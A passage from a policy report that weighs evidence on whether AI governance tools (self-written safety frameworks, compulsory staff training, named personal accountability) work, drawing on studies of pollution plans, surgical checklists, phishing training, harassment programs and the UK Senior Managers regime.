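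The city did little to correct any of this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a commercial compliance guide, reports that across 32 companies, city officials had found one case of possible non-compliance and the state's auditors found 17 more. A newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that officials had particular trouble when employers didn't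 disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

Local Law 144 did change some conduct. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers ask whether they need the tools at all.

California's SB 53 leaves companies less room to exempt themselves, because computing power and revenue determine which ones it covers. But developers still make some judgements that outsiders can't easily check. For instance, a developer must publish a report on a "substantially modified" model, but it initially decides which changes are substantial. If no report appears, outsiders may not know whether the company broke the law or only made a small change.

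### Planning rules in factories and workplaces

Several American states require factories to review their production processes and write a plan for reducing toxic pollution. Each factory sets its own goals, much as an AI developer does in a safety framework. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared factories in states with these rules to factories elsewhere. The factories required to plan reduced their toxic releases more, and they were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution in the first place.

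This is probably the most encouraging evidence for laws like SB 53, because the states let the factories decide how much to cut. But the factories reported their own releases, so part of the reported improvement could be false. Factories also have different incentives from AI developers. A factory that studies its use of chemicals may find that it has been wasting expensive materials, so reducing pollution saves it money. An AI developer that studies its model's dangers is more likely to find a reason to delay a release while its rivals go ahead.

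Evidence on workplace injuries is less favorable. Since July 1991, California has required every employer to run an Injury and Illness Prevention Program, which must state in writing who is responsible for safety and how the employer will find and correct hazards, investigate injuries and train workers. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), written for the research organisation RAND, was the first evaluation of this rule.

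RAND researchers first compared workplace death rates in California with those in other states and found no relative improvement after 1991, when California began requiring employers to have a safety program. They then used insurance and injury records to compare individual workplaces before and after inspections. Injuries fell only where inspectors had cited the employer for breaking a specific requirement of the rule, such as the duty to train workers or investigate injuries. Inspectors issued such citations in about 5% of inspections, and the injury rate at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Most citations under the rule were for not having a program, and injuries did not measurably fall after those.

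Injuries often fall after an unusually bad year anyway, which can make an inspection look more effective than it was. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing the cited workplaces with other inspected workplaces and by separately analysing inspections that followed accidents.

The agency's own leaders gave a likely explanation for the weak results. They said inspectors often asked only whether the employer had a written document. An employer could therefore satisfy the inspector without doing anything the document described.

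The small number of citations also helps to explain why no effect was visible across the state. California inspected 8,000 to 10,000 workplaces a year out of more than 700,000, or a little over 1%. If 5% of those inspections led to a specific citation, at most about 500 workplaces a year received one, or 0.07% of the total. Even a large improvement at those workplaces would hardly affect a statewide figure. To have a large effect, the rule would have had to change the behaviour of employers who had not yet been inspected, and there is little sign that it did. At their first inspection, workplaces were no more likely to have a written program than workplaces first inspected 20 years earlier.

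*The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014) reached a much more positive conclusion about construction, an industry the RAND researchers left out of their workplace comparisons. Using injury rates from 1982 to 2008, it estimated that compulsory programs reduced injuries by 32% in areas where few workers belonged to unions. The effect shrank as union membership rose, perhaps because unions were already pressing employers to take similar precautions. But the estimate relies on comparing whole states, and states that adopt such rules may differ from others in ways the study couldn't control for.

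Frontier AI differs from both cases because it has only a few large developers. Each year, a regulator could visit every company that SB 53 requires to have a framework, whereas it couldn't visit 700,000 workplaces.

### Surgical checklists

A surgical checklist is a short written policy that a team has to carry out together. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, including confirming the patient's identity and the operation before the first cut. In the first multi-hospital study of it, published in 2009, the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0% after hospitals introduced the checklist, and the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

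Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and they reported using it in at least 98% of operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

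The Ontario estimates are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they don't show that the checklist was useless. If the small difference in death rates were real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths in three months across these hospitals. The study does seem to rule out a benefit as large as the one in 2009, when deaths fell by almost half. Ontario's patients had a lower risk of death to begin with, and about 60% had surgery without staying overnight, so there was less room for improvement.

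One explanation for the gap is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the study, considered the reported compliance implausible. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. But teams may be more likely to skip a checklist when the patient is in serious trouble, and Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably accounts for much of the difference.

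They also suggest that people in the earlier studies may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. Most of the other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or a longer set of checks covering the patient's whole stay. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational program or other special effort to introduce the checklist.

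Results were better in Scotland. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, describes a study of all acute hospitals there, in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish medicine is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the checklist itself.

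A surgical checklist is meant to add a second person's judgement by giving a nurse or anaesthetist a moment to object before the surgeon goes ahead. If the team fills it in afterwards, or nobody feels able to object, the surgeon is still acting alone. Surgery is a fairly good comparison for AI releases in this respect, and the same would be true of a release checklist that an AI company completed after announcing the launch date.

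### Can compliance be cosmetic?

Cosmetic compliance means having policies and training that satisfy a rule on paper but leave conduct unchanged. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argues that American law encourages it. In many fields, courts and regulators reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance program. But outsiders have trouble judging whether a program is effective, particularly after something has gone wrong, and a company can easily copy the visible features of a good one. The company can therefore keep profiting from illegal conduct and face a smaller penalty if it is caught.

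Her example comes from harassment law, where some American courts have treated an anti-harassment policy and a complaints procedure as enough to show that an employer took reasonable care. As a result, some employers escaped liability even for repeated and severe harassment. She argues that honest companies also lose out, because they have to buy expensive programs of doubtful value to protect themselves.

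Krawiec found little evidence that compliance programs deter misconduct. In interviews with 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, for example, hardly anyone could recall the company's ethics code changing what they did. She identified only three large studies of the kind of program that federal sentencing guidelines recommend, and none found a deterrent effect. In one, companies whose programs had more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated safety violations. The researchers suggested that some companies might be using the programs to hide management's involvement.

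A more innocent explanation for that last finding is that companies introduce compliance programs after they get into trouble. Krawiec describes the evidence as mixed, accepts that most managers probably want to obey the law, and doesn't argue that cooperative regulation always fails. Bennear later found that factories required to write their own plans did pollute less, which is a reason not to push the argument further than Krawiec does.

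She objects mainly to reducing a company's liability because it has a program, while SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its framework. The defence in Colorado's 2024 law was closer to what she criticizes. Even in California, though, a company sued over an accident could point to its framework as evidence that it had been careful.

A policy written mainly for show might still restrain employees. An engineer who doesn't want to release a model without a safety review is in a stronger position if she can point to a published promise to hold one. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. It also depends on the policy containing a clear enough promise.

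### Which conditions do the AI laws meet?

None of these studies varied one feature of a mandate at a time, so explaining why some mandates worked is partly guesswork. Inspecting practice has the strongest support. California's injury rule helped where inspectors found a particular failure, and Local Law 144 did poorly when it relied on complaints from applicants who couldn't know they had grounds. Of the three state AI laws, only the Illinois one requires a routine outside check on whether developers follow their frameworks. European regulators can read the full frameworks of companies that sign the Code of Practice, and can evaluate models themselves.

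Inspection works better if a policy is specific. An inspector can check whether a company trained its workers or investigated an injury, but it is much harder to check whether its program was "effective". The Code of Practice does better than SB 53 in this respect because its tiers of risk are measurable. But a policy can be very specific, as Ontario's checklists were, and still not work.

The evidence on involving staff is weaker and comes mainly from surgery, where the checklist worked best when combined with training for the whole team or a broader safety program. The American AI laws don't require developers to involve the engineers who test or run a model in writing the framework, so a few managers and lawyers could write all of it. The laws also don't require developers to give those engineers any power to stop a release.

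Feedback also seems to matter if it concerns results. Employers that inspectors had cited under California's injury rule were much less likely to break it again. Ontario's hospitals reported how often they used the checklist, but even a rate of 100% didn't show whether patients were safer. The annual reviews and incident reports under SB 53 provide some feedback. However, a large factory can count its injuries every month, while an AI developer may have no catastrophes to count until its framework has failed. The developer would have to learn from smaller events, such as a safeguard that failed in testing or a release that went ahead before the review had finished.

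Even an Illinois auditor may not discover a skipped review until months after the model's release. The prospect of an audit might deter a company from skipping the review, but the company would still make its decision without an outside judge.

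## Does compulsory training change conduct?

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that provide AI systems, or use them at work, to take steps to help their staff understand AI. The requirement applies whatever the level of risk, so a law firm whose staff use a chatbot has the same duty as a bank that uses AI to score borrowers.

The Act calls this understanding AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. If someone deploys a dangerous system because she doesn't understand it, she is acting unilaterally by mistake, and better training might prevent this.

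### What Article 4 now requires

The original article required organisations to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The European Commission proposed changing this on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026). According to the compliance website Annexa, the proposal would have replaced the duty with encouragement, but the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to keep a weaker duty. Parliament's approach largely prevailed, and the new text took effect on 27 July 2026.

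Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to the copy of the law in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. They must consider what their staff already know, how they will use the AI system and whom it will affect. But they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of AI literacy, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) concludes that the law requires no specific outcome.

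A company therefore has to be able to show what it did and why that suited its staff. Suppose a hospital teaches its radiologists about the typical errors of a scan-reading system and gives its receptionists a short guide to using a chatbot. If it keeps the materials and a record of who received them, it has probably complied, even if a radiologist later misses an obvious error. A hospital that sent everyone the same general video would have a weaker case. Neither hospital has to test anyone, since Article 4 doesn't mention exams, certificates or minimum hours.

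National authorities do most of the enforcement. SAIG, a Dutch compliance website, quotes the Commission as saying that the rules on supervision and enforcement apply from 2 August 2026. Legislators replaced the stricter wording six days before that date, so regulators could never enforce it. The Dutch government consulted the public until 1 June on a law that would designate its supervisors. SAIG puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act as first adopted doesn't list Article 4 among the duties that carry this fine, so the penalty may depend on national law.

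Article 4 may also not cover some of the people who matter most for unilateral deployment. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system on the market or into service, so engineers who test an unreleased model may fall outside it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU, so the duty would still apply to some internal deployment.

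### Phishing tests

The best trials of workplace training concern phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link or reveal a password. Like a harmful release, a successful phishing attack may need only one person to make a mistake. Employers can easily measure the results of training by sending fake phishing emails and counting the clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) covers eight months of simulated phishing tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. All of them had to take an online security course every year. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked links in the test emails about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

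This comparison wasn't randomised. It also had no group that had never taken the course, so it would miss a benefit that never faded. But such a benefit seems unlikely, because in earlier studies people's scores on security quizzes returned to their old level within about five months.

The hospital system also ran a randomised trial of a second kind of training. It divided employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked on a fake email immediately saw a page about how to spot phishing, while the control group saw only an error message. Employees in the training groups were 9.5% less likely to click on later emails, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Click rates varied far more with the choice of email. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56%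 of employees had clicked at least once.

If training reduced AI developers' errors by the same proportion, it would hardly affect the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example of five developers, the chance that at least one releases a harmful system would fall from 41% to about 38%.

The effect was small partly because people ignored the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive exercise were later 19% less likely to click than those who saw one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although Ho and colleagues point out that finishing a page of plain text had no similar benefit.

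Forcing everyone to finish the training might not help either. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports an earlier trial, which Ho and colleagues describe as covering 14,000 employees over 15 months. Half of the participants could see a training page after clicking on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The training may have given people a false sense of security, but we can't tell from these counts alone why more of them clicked repeatedly.

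*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training helped a little, but mainly by reminding people that phishing exists, since they rarely read the material. The researchers concluded that people fall for phishing more through inattention than lack of knowledge. An experiment listed in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) fits this explanation. Ten days after training, people who had learned mindfulness techniques were less likely to fall for a fake request for their university passwords than people who had learned rules for spotting phishing.

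The results of the phishing trials probably apply better to some AI decisions than others. An engineer who quickly edits a live chatbot's instructions between meetings is much like someone clicking through her email. A committee that spends a week reading test results before a release is already paying attention, so it might gain more from knowledge, and we can infer little about it from those trials.

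### Harassment training

American employers have trained staff about sexual harassment for decades, partly because courts treat training as a defence. Surveys of federal workers show little sign that the training reduced harassment. In 1980, when hardly any federal workers had been trained, 42% of women surveyed said they had been harassed in the previous two years. By 1987, three-quarters of the workforce had completed training, and the figure was still 42%.

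Such surveys are hard to interpret, because training may make people more likely to recognise harassment and report it. Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, tried to avoid this problem by studying the share of women in management. Harassment often makes women quit, so a program that reduces it should leave more of them in management. Dobbin and Kalev followed 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002 and compared each employer before and after it introduced a program, controlling for its other policies and trends in its state and industry.

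Training for all employees and training for managers had opposite results. *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire*, a later article by the same researchers (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020), reports that the share of managers who were white women fell by more than 5% after employers introduced training for everyone. A share of 20%, for example, would fall to about 19%. The shares for other groups of women did not change. After employers introduced separate training for managers, the share rose by more than 6% for white women, 5% for Black and Asian American women and 2% for Latinas.

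Dobbin and Kalev think the difference lies in how the courses treat the people taking them. The course for all employees usually listed forbidden behaviour and punishments, so it treated them as suspects. The course for managers taught them to notice early signs of trouble in other people's behaviour and to step in.

The evidence is indirect, since the study did not measure harassment and women leave management for many reasons. Employers may also have introduced training after a scandal that was already driving women away. But a scandal would probably have led to both kinds of training, so it doesn't easily explain why one was followed by losses and the other by gains.

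More recent work suggests that training changes what people know more easily than what they intend to do. *Testing the effectiveness of interactive training on sexual harassment and assault* describes a 90-minute course for field staff at an American state agency. Staff who took the course knew more about preventing harassment, and felt more confident about doing so, than colleagues who hadn't. These gains lasted several months, but the staff's intentions improved less.

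### Surgical teams and airline crews

Airlines began to train crews in teamwork after accidents in which a junior officer had noticed the danger but the captain carried on. The method, called crew resource management, teaches captains to invite objections and junior officers to make them. Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of such training in *Team Training in the Skies*. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers couldn't establish whether it made flying safer. Fatal airline accidents are rare, so a reduction in them is hard to detect.

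Deaths after surgery are common enough to count. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, adapted the airlines' method and made it compulsory for its surgical hospitals from January 2007. Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another about safety risks, to hold a briefing before each operation using a checklist, and to discuss afterwards what had gone wrong. Trainers then phoned each hospital every few months for a year to check whether its teams were following these practices.

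*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 still waiting for it. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in the first group and 7% in the second. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found that complications improved too.

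The administration scheduled hospitals for training partly by the hospitals' own preferences, so this wasn't a randomised trial. The trained hospitals also had more room to improve, because they started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15. Both groups ended with 14. When Neily and colleagues compared hospitals that had been similar at the start, the decline was still about 50% greater in the trained ones. Deaths also fell further the longer a hospital had been in the program, by about 0.5 per 1,000 operations for every three months. This makes it more likely that the program helped, though it probably accounts for less than the full 18% fall in deaths.

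The training's share of the benefit is hard to determine because the hospitals also had to hold the briefings. During some briefings, teams discovered that the patient was taking a blood thinner or still needed a heart check. The briefings made staff use the training at every operation, whereas the phishing course ended when the employee closed the page.

An AI developer could copy most of this. It could bring engineers, safety testers and product managers together for a day, give them a realistic test report that contains a serious flaw, and see whether anyone objects to the release. Its real release reviews could then follow the same steps. The exercise would also measure the relevant conduct more directly than a quiz or an attendance record does.

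### Licences as a form of training

Pilots and nuclear reactor operators must both train and prove that they can do the job. In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and trainees under supervision may operate a reactor's controls. Applicants for a licence take a written exam and an operating test. Once licensed, they must pass another operating test every year, usually in a simulator, where they practise emergencies they may never see in the plant. Airline captains also have their flying checked regularly, and a captain who fails can't carry passengers until she passes.

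A licence can reduce unilateral action even if the required training teaches nobody anything, because licensing limits how many people can act. In the earlier example of 200 engineers with access to a live AI system, the chance of at least one harmful change a year was about 18%. If only 20 licensed engineers have access, the chance falls to about 2%. Training that halved everyone's error rate but left all 200 with access would lower it only to about 10%.

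A company could get the same benefit by restricting access on its own. An official licence adds an examiner who isn't bound by the company's deadlines, and it gives holders a personal stake because they can lose it. It is hard to measure how much safety this adds, because there are no unlicensed reactor crews to compare with.

Licensing would also be harder to design for AI than for nuclear reactors. Reactor examiners know many of the faults an operator may face and can reproduce them in a simulator. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a new model might fail, so an exam might test people only on the dangers of earlier models. The AI Act doesn't set up a personal licence, even for people who oversee high-risk systems.

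### Which mistakes could training prevent?

Training seems most likely to work when the only problem is that someone doesn't know the rule. A new engineer may not realise that editing a chatbot's instructions counts as a change that needs approval. This is easy to teach, and an engineer with no reason to evade the rule will probably follow it. A reminder on the screen where she makes the edit might work better, given the phishing trials' findings on attention.

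Honest misjudgement is harder to correct. Practice with real test reports might help people notice a weak test or a missing result, but none of the studies above examined decisions about releasing an AI model. Shared training could even make a second approver slightly less useful, because staff at every developer might learn to trust the same flawed test and so make more of the same errors.

Training probably does little to prevent deliberate risk-taking, since a course on AI risks wouldn't remove an executive's reason for racing a rival. Some laboratory studies of harassment training are also discouraging, because the men most inclined to harass sometimes became more accepting of harassment afterwards. Team training might encourage the executive's colleagues to object, but it doesn't give them the power to stop her.

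Compulsory training does make a deliberate breach harder to excuse. An engineer who has completed a course on the approval process can't easily claim that she didn't know about it, so her employer or a regulator could more easily hold her responsible.

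## Who answers personally for a deployment decision?

A regulator or an employer can hold someone responsible for a bad release only if it knows whose decision it was. In a large organisation that is often unclear. Engineers report that a system is ready, a committee endorses their report, and the board accepts the committee's advice. If the system then fails, each of them can blame the others. Rules on named accountability prevent this by establishing in advance who will answer for the release.

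Britain has applied such a rule to its banks since March 2016, and no AI law yet goes as far.

### How the Senior Managers regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets.

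The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how a bank appoints a senior manager, such as a finance chief. The bank first makes sure that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, then asks the regulators to approve her. She must have a statement of responsibilities, which lists what she answers for, and the bank keeps a map of how all its senior managers' responsibilities fit together. Below that level, the bank itself certifies each year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

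If the bank breaks a rule in an area assigned to a senior manager, she is liable only if the regulator shows that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament originally passed a law requiring managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it reversed this before the provision took effect. A senior manager may delegate work, but she must choose the delegate sensibly and monitor the result.

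A regulator can fine a senior manager who fails this test, censure her publicly or ban her from the industry. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail commits a separate criminal offence, which carries up to seven years in prison.

The "reasonable steps" test works fairly well when an executive honestly misjudges a system's safety, because even if she is sure the system is safe, she can tell whether she has checked the test results.

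### TSB's computer migration

TSB, a British retail bank with 5.2 million customers, used to rent its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015, and TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would build and run it with help from outside suppliers.

TSB moved most of its operations over one weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. In December 2022 the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

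Four months later, the PRA fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) shows that his responsibility was already documented, so the PRA did not have to work out afterwards who had been in charge. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and the bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt service.

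The PRA did have to show what Abarca had failed to do. TSB had put a few services on the new platform early, and each launch ran into problems, but he didn't make sure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job. On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. The letter also relied on confirmations from the most important suppliers, but SABIS had yet to receive some of these, and the suppliers had attached caveats to them. The PRA described the confirmations as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation".

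Abarca nevertheless vouched for SABIS's readiness in a single paragraph of a memo recommending that the migration go ahead. He hadn't checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically, and the board's papers didn't include the letter. The PRA fined him £81,620, reduced by 30% from £116,600 because he settled early.

The PRA accepted that Abarca and TSB had always believed they would not migrate until they were ready. Abarca had played a key part in postponing the migration once, from November 2017. The PRA punished him for weak checking, and its case did not depend on his knowing that the platform would fail.

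TSB seemed to have several parties judging whether to go ahead, including its board, its chief information officer, Abarca, and SABIS. But they all relied to some extent on the same optimistic assurances, so their errors were correlated. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB, so he was perhaps not the most independent person to assess SABIS. An AI company could make the same mistake if its release committee relied on a one-paragraph summary of a contractor's letter saying that the safeguards should work.

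The fine came five years after the migration and was about 0.2% of what the bank paid. As far as the public record shows, the regulators fined no other TSB executive.

### How often regulators use it, and whether it works

The PRA's action against Abarca was its first for a breach of the conduct rules specific to senior managers, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023). The regime was seven years old by then. In 2018 the two regulators had fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but the conduct rule he broke also applies to ordinary staff.

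Investigations are more common than penalties. The PRA opened 26 investigations into individuals between January 2016 and its 2020 evaluation, and the FCA had 47 open into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. The small number of penalties could mean that managers are behaving well, or that the cases are slow and hard to prove.

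The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms for its evaluation. Of those that replied, 96% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 94% of senior managers. The PRA advised some caution about the results because it was surveying firms it regulates. A bank has little to gain from telling its supervisor that the rules don't work. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* adds that the survey covered less than 10% of regulated firms.

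Bank employees may have less reason to flatter the regulator. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked them whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is mildly encouraging, but the group surveyed was growing, and there is no comparison with similar banks outside the regime.

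Independent researchers face the same problem, because the regime began for all British banks at once, and insurers' senior managers came under a similar one in the same year. The regime also aimed to change the culture of banks, which is hard to measure. Hickman (2022) recounts in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* that every witness before the parliamentary commission agreed this culture had to change. Nobody has convincingly shown how much of any later change the regime caused.

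The approval process is also hard to judge. In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications and withdrew 98, and by the time of the evaluation the PRA had never formally rejected anyone. Some firms presumably withdrew candidates because they expected a refusal, so the absence of rejections doesn't show that approval is automatic.

### The 2026 reforms

The British government and both regulators now want to halve the regime's administrative burden. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several firms consider the annual certificate a formality. Some simplifications took effect in April 2026, and in October the regulators proposed larger ones.

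Proposed reforms to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) would abolish certification, which covers about 139,000 people, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The FCA expects annual compliance costs of £434.5 million to fall by about 53%. Firms could also appoint some senior managers, such as the head of internal audit, by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. The National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) notes that these changes depend on a bill introduced in May 2026, and that the regulators intend to apply final rules in the second half of 2027.

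The proposals would also remove the function Abarca held, the general "other overall responsibility" function. Regulators think firms have overused it as a catch-all, according to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). Firms would have to reassign its holders' responsibilities to other senior managers, so a bank in TSB's position would still have someone accountable for its computer systems. But that person might be further from the work and so better able to justify not knowing that a test was unfinished.

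Some respondents worried that, without regulators' approval, a firm might make an unsuitable appointment under pressure from its group headquarters. Ministers replied that managers whose appointments are only notified to regulators would have the same duties as other managers. The reforms keep the reasonable-steps test and the statement of responsibilities, although firms would no longer send regulators each revision of the statement. An AI law that borrowed from the regime could probably start by applying those two parts to a handful of executives.

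### Three American designs

American law has several other ways to hold an individual responsible for what an organisation does. They differ mostly in what the authorities must prove.

| Rule | Who answers | What the authorities must prove | Sanctions on the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK Senior Managers regime | The senior manager responsible for the area | The firm broke a rule, and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it | Fine, censure or ban |
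| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002), criminal provision | Chief executive and finance chief of a listed company | They certified a financial report knowing that it broke the rules | Up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if wilful, and fines of up to $5 million |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | An officer with authority over the matter | A violation occurred, and the officer had the power to prevent or correct it and didn't | Under food and drug law, up to a year in prison for a first offence |
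| Nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.5 | Anyone who works for a plant's operator or its contractors | The person deliberately caused a violation or gave information she knew to be false | Ban from nuclear work; prosecution under other laws |

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the chief executive and finance chief sign each quarterly and annual report. They certify that to their knowledge it is accurate, and that they have evaluated the controls meant to keep them informed. This makes it hard for them to claim that the accounts were someone else's responsibility, but they can still claim that someone deceived them. Prosecutors used the act against Richard Scrushy, founder of the health company HealthSouth, after a fraud of more than $2 billion. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. He said they had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

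An AI law could similarly require a chief executive to certify that the company followed its safety framework before a release. Certification would discourage outright lies, but a chief executive who honestly overrated the model, or who had written a weak framework, could sign without risk.

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, ignorance is not an excuse. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. After federal inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, he left the problem to subordinates he considered dependable, but the inspectors still found signs of rodents when they returned. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to fix the problem. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the problem.

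Courts have since imposed heavier penalties on this basis. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, to three months in jail each after a salmonella outbreak, even though the government hadn't found that they knew their eggs were contaminated. Many people think it unfair to jail someone for a violation they didn't know about. The doctrine also applies only when there is an underlying violation, and rats in a food warehouse are easier to recognise as one than an inadequate safeguard in an AI model.

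The nuclear rule covers a narrower range of fault, but it applies to everyone from the site director to a contractor's engineer. It covers an intentional breach of the company's own procedures or instructions if the breach would cause the company to violate its legal requirements. An equivalent rule for AI would let a regulator act directly against an employee who knowingly skipped a review promised in her company's framework.

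One such case is Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked operators of similar plants about cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel, and it wanted vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, gave the commission reassuring accounts of earlier inspections, and the commission let the plant run until February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. The reactor's high-pressure water was being held back by a thin inner lining that was not designed to do so.

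FirstEnergy paid $28 million to settle a criminal case, on top of a $5.45 million civil fine. Prosecutors charged two employees and a contractor with misleading the commission, but no senior executive stood trial. Juries convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, and Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, and acquitted the contractor. Geisen and Siemaszko each received three years' probation, and Geisen also received four months of home confinement and a $7,500 fine.

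The commission had also banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years. He challenged the ban and won, because the commission's staff hadn't proved that he knew his statements were false. The jury could have convicted him for deliberately avoiding the truth, but the rule on deliberate misconduct required actual knowledge. A rule like this is therefore best at stopping employees who knowingly break rules, and would do little about honest over-optimism.

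### Blame, insurance and recruitment

A common fear about personal liability is that it falls on the people who wrote the documents while those who set the deadlines go free, and the Davis-Besse case supports that fear. Siemaszko's supporters said that he had pressed for the reactor to be cleaned and had become a scapegoat. The Senior Managers regime addresses this by assigning responsibility to senior managers before anything happens, and at TSB an executive was penalised.

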